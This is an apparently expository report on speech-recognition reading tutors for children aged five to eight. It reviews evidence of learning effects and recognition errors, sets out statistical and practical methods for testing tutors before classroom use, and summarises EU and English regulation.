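In the studies described earlier, children who talked to toys and robots repeated themselves, spoke louder, or decided that the robot didn't want to talk to them. There is less evidence from reading tutors, and most of it is indirect.

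*An ASR-enabled Reading Tutor*, by the Dutch researchers Bai, Hubers and colleagues (2023), reports the most direct test of a speech tutor's feedback. The team randomly assigned 752 first graders in 44 schools to three versions of a tutor, which the children used for at least two ten-minute sessions a week over six weeks. Children read each list or story twice. Between readings, one version told them which words they had got wrong, another asked them to reread some words without saying why, and the third gave no feedback.

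The tutor marked about 6% of words as wrong on the first reading. On the second reading, the recogniser scored those words 26 points higher on its own scale with explicit feedback, 24 points higher with implicit feedback and 20 points higher with no feedback.

Most of the gain therefore came without feedback. Bai and colleagues suggest that children learned from practice alone or, as informal observations indicated, began to speak more clearly. Part of the gain may not reflect real improvement, because a word that scores badly partly by chance will tend to score better next time, even if the child reads it the same way. Words marked right on the first reading scored slightly lower on the second, which fits this explanation.

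Chance should affect all three groups alike, so the extra four to six points are better evidence that feedback helped. That is roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. But the children who got feedback also got more practice. Before the second attempt, they heard the correct words and reread the ones they had missed, according to an earlier report on the same tutor, *The Effects of Implicit and Explicit Feedback in an ASR-based Reading Tutor* (Bai, Hubers and colleagues, 2022). The report adds that nobody yet knew whether the gains lasted.

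The recogniser also measured the outcome, so a child who learned to speak in a way it accepted would appear to read better. The tutor gave children words they should already have been able to read, so real mistakes were scarce and false corrections could have outnumbered right ones. The developers had set the tutor's threshold to match teachers' judgements as closely as possible, which should have helped, but the results don't separate children whom the tutor corrected rightly from those it corrected wrongly.

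Children also read marked words more slowly the second time, even without feedback, so the slowdown can't simply be a reaction to being corrected. Bai and colleagues think the children noticed their own mistakes.

In the Reading Tutor trial, children's attitudes to reading worsened slightly over the year, by about the same amount whether or not they used the tutor. That is mildly reassuring, though this tutor was designed to avoid criticism. Some children refuse to use a tutor at all. The New Mexico girl's brother looked at Amira once and wouldn't start, so its mistakes can't have been the reason.

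### What reading tutors have taught

Mostow and colleagues ran a seven-month trial with 178 pupils in grades 1 to 4 at two schools in an affluent American suburb. They paired classmates with similar reading scores and randomly assigned one of each pair to use the Reading Tutor for about 20 minutes a day, while the other had the school's usual silent reading time. The tutor group averaged 19 hours on the program.

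The table gives effect sizes, which are differences between the groups divided by a standard deviation. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the tutor had no effect.

| Skill | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|
| Reading real words | 1.45 | < 0.001 |
| Spelling | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Blending sounds into words | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.09 |
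| Reading nonsense words | about 0 | 0.67 |
| Attitude to reading | about 0 | 0.98 |

The effect on real words is very large for a school programme and much larger than the other effects. Mostow and colleagues themselves call the contrast with fluency puzzling. The gains in spelling and blending are probably a more reliable guide to what such a tutor can do.

Even the size of the overall effect depends on how it is calculated. The paper gives 1.11 for total reading, while Evidence for ESSA's *Amira*, an independent rating of the program, gives 0.64 for the same trial. The paper's figure is the difference between the groups' scores divided by the spread that remains after adjusting for factors such as starting scores. That spread is smaller than the ordinary spread, which probably explains most of the gap between the two figures.

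Recent studies of current products mostly find smaller effects, and few are randomised. Evidence for ESSA describes a comparison of 15,424 Texas pupils, matched on starting scores and background, in which Amira's effect was 0.26 in kindergarten and 0.06 in first grade. Kindergartners' speech is harder to recognise, so if recognition errors were the main limit on learning, one would expect a smaller effect in kindergarten than in first grade. The two grades differ in many other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that children automatically learn more from a tutor with a more accurate recogniser.

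Amira also commissioned a study in Louisiana, *Amira Learning in Louisiana Public schools* (Shah, Scanlan and Wall, 2025). It found a small but statistically significant benefit from kindergarten to third grade, according to *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction* (Schwartz, 2025). Schwartz found no published study of SoapBox's effect on reading achievement.

The LitLab study compared 208 LitLab pupils with 202 similar pupils in other classrooms and reported an effect of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.60) after less than 14 weeks. However, the teachers had volunteered, and the only starting score was "ready" or "at risk", so the LitLab pupils may have had stronger teachers or begun as better readers. The researchers had planned to use scores on separate reading skills, but none of these showed a statistically significant gain after correction for the number of tests.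 They say the 0.38 result needs scrutiny before it can be trusted.

Many children hardly use these programs. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials in which pupils were given an AI literacy platform to use either alone or with a person who kept them engaged. Nearly half of those assigned to work alone never used it, even though they had time set aside, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. The human helpers increased use but not reading achievement. Both groups had the platform, so the trials don't show whether it works better than ordinary lessons. They also don't show whether being misheard made children use it less.

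### Why an imperfect tutor can still help

The strongest argument for using these tutors despite their errors is that, for much of the day, children have nobody else to listen to them read. Mostow and colleagues calculate that a teacher with 20 pupils and a two-hour reading lesson could listen to each child for only six minutes a day, even if the teacher did nothing else. They cite one study in which children got less than five minutes of such help a week.

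Much of a tutor's help also works without accurate recognition. A child using the Reading Tutor could click on any hard word for help. The tutor could also step in when a child paused for a long time, which only requires detecting silence. This probably explains how children learned from a program that caught only about a quarter of mistakes in recordings from the following school year. The trial can't confirm this because it compared the whole tutor with silent reading.

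Having the child read a known text reduces the damage further, since the tutor can always give the right word even when it has misjudged what the child said. A teacher who wants to know whether a class is reading faster than in September can use scores that are wrong about many individual words, as long as the errors don't change over the year. Flasterstein and colleagues argue that even a transcript with 20% or 30% of its words wrong may be better than no transcript. That is reasonable for a teacher who can check the transcript against the recording. The argument is weaker for live corrections, because a five-year-old can't check them.

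None of these studies varied the recogniser's error rate while keeping the rest of the tutor the same. It is therefore unknown how much a false correction reduces learning, whether a missed mistake reduces it less, or how many of either a child will tolerate. None of the studies even compared maths tutors or tutors that recognise gestures with ordinary lessons. For reading, researchers could partly answer these questions from the Dutch tutor's logs if listeners marked which flagged words the children had read correctly and researchers compared how the children did on those words afterwards.

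Boston University (2026) has announced a randomised trial that will compare Amira with one-on-one human tutoring and typical classroom instruction. The trial should give much better evidence of whether the tutor works. The researchers would also need to score a sample of the children's readings by hand to learn how much Amira's recognition errors matter.

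## Tests that reveal failures before a tutor reaches the classroom

A developer can find many recognition failures before a tutor wrongly corrects any child. The tests need about thirty children at each age, recordings from working classrooms, and people to write down what the children said and meant. If a tutor fails on about 20% of turns, thirty children are enough to estimate that rate to within about 5 percentage points, but too few to detect a modest difference between groups, such as children who speak different dialects.

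The table lists the tests in order. The evidence for the earlier ones comes partly from adult speech. The case for those marked "inferred" rests on reasoning from failures that researchers have found, not on trials of the tests themselves.

| Step | Failure it exposes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit by year of age, dialect, home language and speech disorder | Poor results for one group, hidden in an average | Published |
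| Keep test children, schools and texts out of training | Accuracy that depends on familiar voices or sentences | Published for voices and texts, inferred for schools |
| Record on the tutor's own device in working classrooms | Trouble with distance, echo and other voices | Published |
| Have two people write literal and intended transcripts | Mistakes in the reference, and misreadings that tidy transcripts hide | Published |
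| Score each stage and the whole chain | Missed turns, and errors that build up between stages | Published |
| Give adults and human listeners the same tasks | Confusing questions and unusable recordings | Published for listeners, inferred for adult speakers |
| Add stress tests | Invented words, a neighbour's answer, hidden hands | Published for sound, inferred for cameras |
| Count wrong feedback and requests to repeat | Confident replies to unclear speech | Inferred |
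| Run the tutor silently beside a teacher | Wrong replies in real lessons | Inferred |
| Pilot in stages with stopping rules | Children giving up or learning mistakes | Inferred |
| Repeat the tests after every update | A new version that is worse for some children | Inferred |

### Whom to recruit

Testers should recruit five-, six-, seven- and eight-year-olds separately, because error rates fall sharply after kindergarten. *Best Practices and Considerations for Child Speech Corpus Collection and Curation* (Hansen, Dutta and Grand, 2025) treats ages five to eight as one stage of speech development, which is reasonable for planning a general collection but too broad for testing a tutor. Testers should also note each child's dialect, home languages and any speech or hearing difficulty.

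These notes matter because groups often differ in several ways at once. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of the Fair-speech collection in which men's word error rate was twice women's. The men were far more likely to be African American, so dialect may explain part of the gap. If most of the five-year-olds in a tutor's test attend one noisy school, the noise will similarly look like an effect of age. Recruiting children of every age from every school avoids this.

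Herron and colleagues also give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each of two groups:

n = 2(a + b)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest gap worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers. The values a and b depend on how often the tester will accept a false alarm or a missed gap. For a gap of 10 percentage points, a standard deviation of 15 points, the usual 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, they get about 35 speakers per group. That figure is for a two-sided test, which looks for a gap in either direction. The one-sided test they describe needs only 28. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes four times as many speakers, about 140 per group.

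Dividing the children into more groups soon makes the test impractical. Four ages, three language backgrounds, and the presence or absence of a speech disorder make 24 groups, and testing 35 children in each would require 840 children. Testers could more realistically recruit 30 children of each age, then add children from the one or two groups that matter most to the schools. With only three children who stammer, testers can describe what went wrong for each child but can't estimate an error rate for children who stammer.

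Herron and colleagues suggest checking the test itself by comparing groups that shouldn't differ. For adults, they propose comparing age groups within middle age, when voices change little. A tester working with children could compare those born in odd months with those born in even months. A large gap would suggest that something is wrong with the sample.

### How much thirty children can tell

Suppose 30 children each take 40 turns, and the tutor fails on 20% of the 1,200 turns. If the turns were independent, the margin of error would be 2.3 percentage points. But a tutor that misunderstands a child once is more likely to misunderstand the same child again. The within-child correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if outcomes for the same child are no more alike than outcomes for different children, and 1 if the tutor always fails with some children and never with others.

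Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of turns per child. With 40 turns and a correlation of 0.1, D is 1 + 39 × 0.1, or 4.9. The 1,200 turns therefore carry as much information as 1,200 / 4.9, or about 245, independent ones. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 245), which is 5.0 percentage points.

| Children | Turns each | Total turns | Equivalent independent turns | Margin of error (points) |
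|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 1,200 | 245 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 80 | 2,400 | 270 | 4.8 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 414 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 490 | 3.5 |

Doubling the length of each session hardly helps. Even unlimited recordings of thirty children cannot provide more information than 300 independent turns would. Recording 20 turns from each of sixty children gives a better estimate than recording 80 from each of thirty, and it requires half as much speech.

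The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that testers should replace with an estimate from their first recordings. If the correlation is 0.2, the margin for thirty children with 40 turns each rises to 6.7 points.

Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated what happens when researchers ignore correlation between errors. They generated errors for two recognisers on 3,000 utterances, in blocks of 30 with a correlation of 0.1 within each block. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the difference between the recognisers contained the true value only 69.2% of the time. On two real collections of adult conversation, intervals that accounted for the correlation were about 1.5 and 2 times as wide as the ordinary ones.

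Resampling whole blocks of data, in this case all of a child's turns, gives a confidence interval for a tutor's failure rate. If thirty children were tested, the program draws thirty at random from that group, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the turns of each child drawn and calculates the failure rate. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Children at one school also share a room and a teacher, so a test that covers many schools should resample schools instead. A test in a single school can't show how much results vary between schools, however many children take part.

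Many hours of audio can come from very few speakers. Li and colleagues describe a preschool evaluation in which 85 minutes of the audio came from microphones worn by four children.

### Results for each child

With a pooled failure rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.1, children's true rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If they follow a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling rates, about seven of the thirty children will have failure rates below 10%, and two or three will have rates above 40%. A school can't see this variation from the pooled rate alone.

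*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, cites a similar result from software that recognises emotion in speech, where good overall accuracy hid very low accuracy for some speakers. It also cites evidence that a model with similar accuracy for each group may still treat individuals unequally.

Pooling also gives talkative children more weight. If the tutor fails on 10 of one child's 100 turns and 5 of another child's 10, the pooled rate is 15 / 110, or 14%, but the average of the two children's rates is 30%. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging within each speaker first. Both figures are useful because a large difference between them suggests that the tutor works worse for quiet children.

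Herron and colleagues also suggest that researchers may sometimes leave out extreme speakers when estimating how a recogniser treats a group. In a tutor's test, that would remove the children it is most important to find.

A single child's failure rate is imprecise, though. With 40 turns and a true rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Even if the tutor failed every child equally often, two or three of the thirty would show a rate of 30% or more by chance, but almost none would reach 40%. Testers should therefore bring back the children with the worst results for a second session before deciding the tutor can't understand them.

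### Familiar voices and familiar sentences

If recordings of the same child appear in both training and testing, a model may do well partly because it has learned that child's voice. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) tested this with software that detects depression from speech. Accuracy was high when the same speakers appeared in training and testing, but fell substantially with new speakers.

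The effect can be much smaller in speech recognition. *WAXAL* (2026), which presents a collection of African-language speech, fine-tuned recognisers in 13 languages, with and without the test speakers in the training data. Models that had not trained on the test speakers kept more than 94% of the improvement from fine-tuning. *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models* (2021) tested an older recogniser and found that sentences repeated between the training and test data inflated the results more than repeated voices did. But on a collection with very few voices, the error rate rose above 70% when the test voices were new.

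Collections of children's speech often have few speakers, so keeping each child's recordings in either the training set or the test set is a simple precaution, but not every study takes it. *Transcribing Children's Speech* divided its cleaner Dutch collection by utterance, so some children may have been in both sets. Its low error rate of about 5% on that collection may therefore slightly understate the errors it would make with new children.

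A reading app that will always use the same 200 sentences can fairly be tested on them, but one that adds new stories every month needs to be tested on stories that were not in its training data. Leaving whole schools out of the training data as well makes it possible to test the tutor on new rooms and local accents. When a tutor uses a commercial model whose training data is undisclosed, new recordings are the safest choice, because the model may have been trained on published ones.

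### Recording in a working classroom

The test should use the tutor's own tablet, stand and loudspeaker, at the distance from which children will use them. A second recorder, clipped to the child, should run throughout the session. It gives transcribers clearer sound and lets them find turns that the tutor missed, which don't appear in the tutor's log.

Hansen and colleagues recommend checking the signal-to-noise ratio of recordings, and consider a ratio above 20 decibels good. At 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. This advice is useful for collecting training data, but discarding every recording below 20 decibels from a test would remove many of the turns where the tutor is most likely to fail.

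Testers should also keep the software's usual settings. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services on adults with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Microsoft's default setting stopped transcribing during long pauses, so the researchers switched to a continuous one, which made sense for their comparison. But if a tutor uses the default setting, its testers need to keep it, because transcription will also stop when a child pauses for a long time halfway through counting.

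Hansen and colleagues found it hard to collect good recordings when a teacher or parent had to manage both the children and the equipment. A member of the test team should therefore be in the room.

### Two people, two transcripts

Each transcriber should write a literal and an intended transcript. They should work separately and without seeing the tutor's output, which could influence what they hear. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022) describes a stricter method with three independent transcribers. If at least two of their transcripts match, the matching text becomes the reference. Otherwise, another transcriber listens and picks one of the three or writes a new one.

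Mistakes in the reference transcript count against the recogniser. If 5% of the reference words are wrong, a recogniser that transcribes every word correctly will still appear to have an error rate of about 5%.

How well people agree depends on what they have to write down. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, the two annotators agreed that 45.4% of the recordings in the noisier Dutch collection were misread, and at least one judged 53.9% to be misread. They therefore disagreed on 8.5%, which implies a kappa of about 0.83, good agreement beyond chance. Agreeing on individual speech sounds is harder. *BabAR* (2026), which describes a phone recogniser for young children, reports that published agreement ranges from 51% to 97%. The recogniser's developers think that unclear speech and imperfect transcripts explain a meaningful part of its 42.1% phone error rate.

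A single average for agreement can also mislead, because a few hard recordings may make all the transcripts look unreliable. In *AusKidTalk* (2026), by Szalay, Nan and colleagues, nine people corrected automatic transcripts of Australian children's stories. They did well enough on only 15 of 25 check tasks, but most of the other ten involved the same difficult recording. Testers should therefore report agreement for each age and task.

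Testers should keep turns that people disagree on or that contain marked noise or disfluencies, and report them separately, because a tutor will have to handle them too. The Dutch researchers removed such recordings from the noisier collection when calculating word error rates. This cut the collection from 2,343 recordings to 1,047, and the share of misread ones from about half to a fifth. The best model's error rate of 70% therefore comes from the easier part of that collection.

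Some turns will be unintelligible to both transcribers. Hansen and colleagues advise transcribers to record their best guess after three tries and to mark words they can't understand. A tutor should respond to a turn that nobody understands by asking the child to repeat it.

### Finding the stage that failed

Testers can locate a problem by replacing one stage at a time with human work. Suppose a tutor responds wrongly to 20% of turns, but to 15% when people mark where each turn begins and ends, and to 6% when people also supply the transcripts. Turn detection then accounts for about 5 percentage points of the errors, speech recognition for 9, and interpretation and reply for the remaining 6. This works only for a chain of modules, because testers can judge only the final reply when a single model does everything.

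Google's intent score in the Kid Space home trial fell by roughly half when missed turns counted as failures, so a test needs to include every turn the child takes.

Standard tests of speech recognisers also tend to report a single word error rate, calculated in one way, for all speakers. Mei and colleagues criticise each of these choices. They first show that the rules for cleaning up transcripts can change which service appears best. With little cleaning, Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service on speech from people with aphasia. After they removed filler words, word fragments and repetitions from both the reference transcript and the recogniser's output, Amazon did significantly better. Scoring recognisers for a tutor against both the speaker's literal words and what the speaker meant to say would show whether the best choice depends on these rules.

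Grouping speakers too broadly also hid differences in performance. The services' average word error rate was 7% for people without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia. Whisper ranked third out of six for a mild type of aphasia but last for the most severe type. Similarly, the recogniser that works best for eight-year-olds may be a poor choice for five-year-olds.

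Their third criticism is that word error rate doesn't distinguish an ordinary mistake from an invented sentence. Testers could separately count how often a tutor's transcript contains a plausible answer that the child never gave. The six services date from October 2023, so their ranking is out of date, but the criticisms of the method still hold.

### Adults and human listeners

Adults should do the same lesson as the children on the same tablet. If the tutor fails on 2% of the adults' turns and 20% of the children's, the failures come mainly from how children speak and behave. If it fails on 15% of the adults' turns, the room or the wording of the questions is a more likely cause.

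Human listeners' transcripts show how much of a recording anyone could have understood. Zhang, Sebastian and Monaghan (2025), in *Automated Speech Intelligibility Assessment Using AI-Based Transcription in Children with Cochlear Implants*, tested this with 58 Australian five-year-olds. The children repeated short sentences into a headset microphone in a quiet room. An older version of Whisper and adults who had never heard the children then transcribed the recordings. The table gives word error rates, measured against the sentence each child was asked to repeat.

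| Children | Human listeners | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| 24 with normal hearing | 15.2–19.2% | 20.5% |
| 10 with cochlear implants | 18.7–21.2% | 22.8% |
| 24 with hearing aids | 30.8–32.8% | 40.7% |

For children with normal hearing, Whisper did only slightly worse than people, so much of its error rate probably reflects unclear speech or children who changed the sentence. For children with hearing aids, Whisper did at least 8 points worse than people, so there is more room for a better recogniser to improve on its results.

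Testers should play listeners the tablet's recording, not the clip-on microphone's. Half the listeners could also see the tutor's question, since the tutor has it too. A teacher who knows the child may understand more than any stranger. Testers also need adult viewers for written answers, because adults in the Florida study misread about a fifth to a quarter of five-year-olds' drawings.

### Making the task harder on purpose

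Ordinary lessons may contain too few difficult moments to measure, so testers should create some. They should change one thing at a time and compare each child's results with that child's own results under normal conditions.

To test one-word answers, children can read or repeat numbers that sound alike, such as "thirteen" and "thirty". The script should include wrong answers. If the tutor asks for 3 + 4 and the child says "eleven" as instructed, a tutor that accepts the answer has registered the expected "seven" instead of the word the child said.

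For the silence test, which needs no child, testers leave the tutor listening to a classroom for ten minutes after it asks a question and count how often it replies as though a child had spoken. They should also add silence to real recordings. Mei and colleagues found 56 invented passages in Whisper's transcripts, 53 of them in transcripts of people with aphasia. In a separate experiment, they made small edits to some recordings, such as adding seconds of silence, and Whisper invented text for 85 recordings of people with aphasia and 65 of people without it. Long pauses also made invented text more likely, which is a concern for children who stop to think.

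*Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports that when two people talk at once, recognisers often transcribe only the louder one, while human annotators usually transcribe both. To test this, one child can answer "five" while a loudspeaker in the next seat plays another child saying "nine", first quietly and then as loudly as the child at the tablet. Transcribing "nine" is worse than transcribing nothing, because the tutor will correct the child for something a neighbour said.

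To test the camera, children can lean over the cubes, point from the edge of the picture, or leave their seat while the answer is still on the mat. The tutor should detect that its view is incomplete instead of reporting the visible cubes as the full count.

### Wrong feedback and requests to repeat

Listeners should then judge whether the tutor's reply to each turn was right. Silence counts as wrong if the child had finished answering. Requests to repeat should have their own category so that testers can distinguish a careful tutor from an accurate one. The figures for these two tutors are invented.

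| Per 100 turns | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right reply | 79 | 70 |
| Wrong reply | 18 | 6 |
| Asks the child to repeat | 3 | 24 |

Tutor B has a much lower wrong-feedback rate, but it asks again in nearly a quarter of turns, and some six-year-olds will stop answering. The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Tutor B asks again too often if human listeners easily understood 20 of the 24 turns it asked about, but most of its requests are justified if they understood only five.

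Failures caused by a child's pronunciation tend to recur, so testers should also observe the second attempt and check whether the tutor then offers another way to answer.

### Silent runs and staged pilots

In a silent run, the tutor listens to a lesson and composes its replies but doesn't play them. The teacher responds to the child as usual, and listeners later judge what the tutor would have said. This exposes the tutor's false corrections in a real lesson without any child hearing them.

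A silent run works best for reading aloud, because the page largely determines what the child says next. In a conversation, the teacher's reply affects what the child says next, so testers have to judge each of the tutor's replies separately. Children may also speak more freely to a teacher than to a tablet. A silent run also can't show whether a child would believe a wrong correction, repeat the answer or give up.

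A pilot can begin with five or six children, each sitting beside an adult who can overrule the tutor, then move to one class and later to several schools. The developer and the schools should agree beforehand on when to stop. To protect the individual child, the tutor could call an adult after giving two wrong replies in a row. The adult also needs a way to stop the tutor, since it often won't know that its reply was wrong. The whole pilot could pause if the rate of wrong feedback exceeds an agreed limit at any age, or exceeds 40% for the same child in two sessions.

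A small pilot can't rule out rare problems. If none of thirty children becomes upset enough to stop, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. At higher rates, fewer than 5% of pilots this size would have no cases.

### After an update

Commercial models change faster than researchers publish tests of them. By the time Mei and colleagues' study appeared in June 2026, Google had released two newer versions of the model they had tested in 2023. A tutor's language model or camera software can also change when the recogniser stays the same.

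Testers can replay recordings through the old and new versions of a tutor and compare the results turn by turn. Suppose the old version fails on 240 of 1,200 turns and the new one on 216. The new version might have fixed 84 turns and broken 60 others. If most of those 60 come from three children, the update has made the tutor worse for them even though the average improved. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* cites multilingual tests in which gaps for the worst-served groups persisted or widened as average error rates fell.

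Replayed recordings can't test everything, because a new version that answers sooner or asks a different question would have changed what the child did next. The developer should therefore run a few live sessions after each major update. The developer should never train the tutor on the stored recordings, and adding some new ones each year would help keep the test valid.

### A reading tutor in Mali

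The Bambara reading app from Mali shows why a laboratory test and a classroom trial need to cover the same ages. In *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading in Bambara*, Dembele, Diarra and colleagues (2026) rightly tested on 11 readers and 11 books absent from the training data and measured speed on an ordinary phone. Their best type of model processed eight seconds of speech on the phone in less than one second.

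After fine-tuning, the word error rate was 0.22 overall and 0.29 for children under ten. The test had only 11 readers, and the under-tens were probably one or two of them, since they supplied 93 utterances against 527 from readers aged ten to fifteen. They may all have been nine, because the collection campaign recorded children aged 9 to 18. The rate of 0.29 is therefore little guide to how well the app would recognize a six-year-old's speech.

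Evaluators judged the app suitable for continued use in nine of its ten classroom trials, though eight of these revealed minor problems. All the readers were ten or older. The trials recorded how children used the app and whether its feedback seemed clear and useful, but the results don't include how many times the feedback was wrong.

Dembele and colleagues state the children's ages clearly and call for more recordings of younger readers, so anyone who used the trials to justify buying the app for a first-grade class would be at fault. A sensible next step would be to run the app silently with younger children to measure how often it misjudges them before they hear its feedback.

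### Cost, consent and synthetic children

Transcription is likely to be one of the largest costs. If 30 children at each of four ages take 40 turns each, that gives 4,800 turns, or four hours of speech at three seconds a turn. Correcting the transcripts of the Australian stories took 11 times as long as the speech itself. At that rate, one full transcript would take 44 hours. Two people producing two full transcripts each would need 176 hours in total, more than four weeks of full-time work for one person. Writing a literal transcript from scratch would probably take longer. By comparison, Flasterstein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train each of the best Pasketti entries cost only $50 to $250.

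Software can reduce the work, with some risk. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, the best model's output exactly matched the printed text for 42% of recordings in the cleaner collection. The child had read correctly in 98.3% of those cases, so people could skip them when preparing training data. But skipping them in a test of a reading tutor would hide the other 1.7%, where the child misread the text and the software missed it.

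Parents must consent, and Hansen and colleagues warn that ethics approval can take months. The recorder will also pick up classmates, so testers must either include them in the consent plan or remove their voices. Children should be able to stop at any time. Parents who agree may differ from those who refuse, and if few families who speak another language at home respond, the test would leave out children who are especially important to include.

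Privacy also limits which products testers can examine. Zhang and colleagues considered only recognisers that ran offline because they didn't want to send children's recordings over the internet, but many tutors depend on online services. Hansen and colleagues note that ethics rules may forbid uploading recordings to such services, partly because it isn't always clear whether a company keeps copies. One solution is for an independent tester to hold the recordings and run each developer's model on them. *Horton hears a word* (2026), a SciPy conference talk from DrivenData, discusses the trade-offs of testing public models on private recordings. It also raises a similar problem with personal details: testers need them to find unfair results, but they can identify a child. For example, readers of a published table could easily recognise the only eight-year-old in a school who stammers.

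Synthetic child speech avoids some of these problems. A program can produce thousands of versions of "thirteen" and "thirty" at chosen pitches and noise levels, without recording a new child each time. One of Pasketti's noisy-classroom winners trained partly on synthetic single words, so such speech may be useful for training. It may work less well for testing, because synthetic voices may lack the hesitations, restarts and inconsistent sounds that make five-year-olds hard to understand, and a recogniser trained on the same voice generator may score unusually well on them. Developers could use synthetic speech for a quick check after each update. A new failure on a clear "thirteen" would be a reason to stop, but an update that passed would still need testing on real recordings.

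## What the rules require and what schools can ask for

As of December 2026, a company can sell a tutor to schools in Europe or the United States without publishing how often it misunderstands five- to eight-year-olds. The EU will require accuracy figures for some educational software from December 2027, but draft guidance would exclude most tutors from that requirement. The English government expects realistic testing but sets no pass mark. The main US rule on children's data covers what companies do with recordings. It doesn't cover how well software understands children, and it limits some of the ways to measure that.

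### Which tutors the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these are systems meant to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tutor that evaluates students is high-risk if the results count towards a grade or a similar decision, but giving feedback during learning does not make it high-risk.

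The high-risk rules therefore don't cover a reading app that only corrects a child who says "shop" for "ship". They do cover the app if it also writes end-of-unit reports that the teacher uses for grades. They also cover a test that a school uses to place children in beginner or advanced classes, or to decide how much special-needs support a child gets. Having a teacher approve the result doesn't change the classification.

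A tutor that moves children between levels is harder to classify. The draft excludes software that adjusts the difficulty of its material but includes software that determines the most suitable course or "training module" for a student to follow next. Moving a child to a new book level could fit either description. Companies and schools need a clearer answer because recognition errors can put a child at the wrong level.

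Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose the company states. A company could avoid the high-risk rules by selling a recogniser for practice only, but schools would then have to keep its scores out of their grading. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can also be exempt. Under the European Union's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system that profiles people can never use this exemption, and a company claiming the exemption must document its reasoning before sale.

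According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 with no timetable for adoption, and even a final version would not be binding.

### Accuracy figures from December 2027

For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. A company would therefore struggle to defend a reading test for six-year-olds that it had tried only on adults. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the company must declare in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate".

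The Act sets no minimum accuracy, though, and lets companies choose a measure that makes their software look good. A company could declare a low word error rate for software that never detects a misreading, like the baseline program in Apple's study, which always returned the printed sentence.

Technical standards could settle which measures to use, but the European standards bodies are still developing most of them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on how companies manage quality.

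The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for fields such as education and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The later date may apply to a robot sold as a toy.

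Systems already on the market also get a grace period, which generally lasts until their design changes significantly. Developers update tutors often, and it is unclear whether replacing the recogniser would count as a significant change.

### The ban on inferring emotions

One rule in the Act already applies to every kind of tutor. Since February 2025, companies may not sell, and schools may not use, AI that infers people's emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A tutor that infers boredom from a child's face or frustration from their voice would break this rule unless an exception applied.

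Working out what a child wants is different from inferring an emotion, so a tutor may still decide that "eleven, twelve" means the child is counting, or that "what's this one?" is a request for help. The Commission's 2025 guidance interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from written text alone. A transcript of "this is boring" is therefore safer to act on than a bored tone. A single model that works directly on the audio has access to both the words and the tone, so its developer may find it harder to show that the tutor ignores the tone. It is less clear whether sounding unsure of an answer counts as an emotion, and a tutor might well be more useful if it could respond to that.

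In England, by contrast, the Department for Education's product safety standards for schools, *Generative AI* (2026), call for products to detect "negative emotional cues in language or behaviour". The EU's safety exception might cover a tool that alerts an adult to a child in distress, but it would be hard to apply to a tutor that makes lessons livelier when a child looks bored.

### What England expects

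The English standards are guidance, mainly for suppliers. The Department for Education expects suppliers to test their products with "a diverse and realistic range of potential users", test new versions before release, and support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". They should also state the ages a product is for. A sensible reading is that a supplier selling a speech tutor to Year 1 should have tested it with five- and six-year-olds in classrooms. The standards set no error rate, though, and don't mention speech recognition.

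Several of the other standards can't work unless the tutor understands the child. Products should alert staff when a pupil says something that suggests a safeguarding problem, and should show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. If the speech recogniser turns a frightened child's sentence into something harmless, staff get no alert. If it misses a quiet "thirteen", the tutor may act as if the child hasn't tried.

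Under the standards, products should also record inputs and responses. These records could help a school check a tutor, but only if they include audio. If a child says "five" and the log contains only the word "bye", nobody reading it can tell that the recogniser made a mistake.

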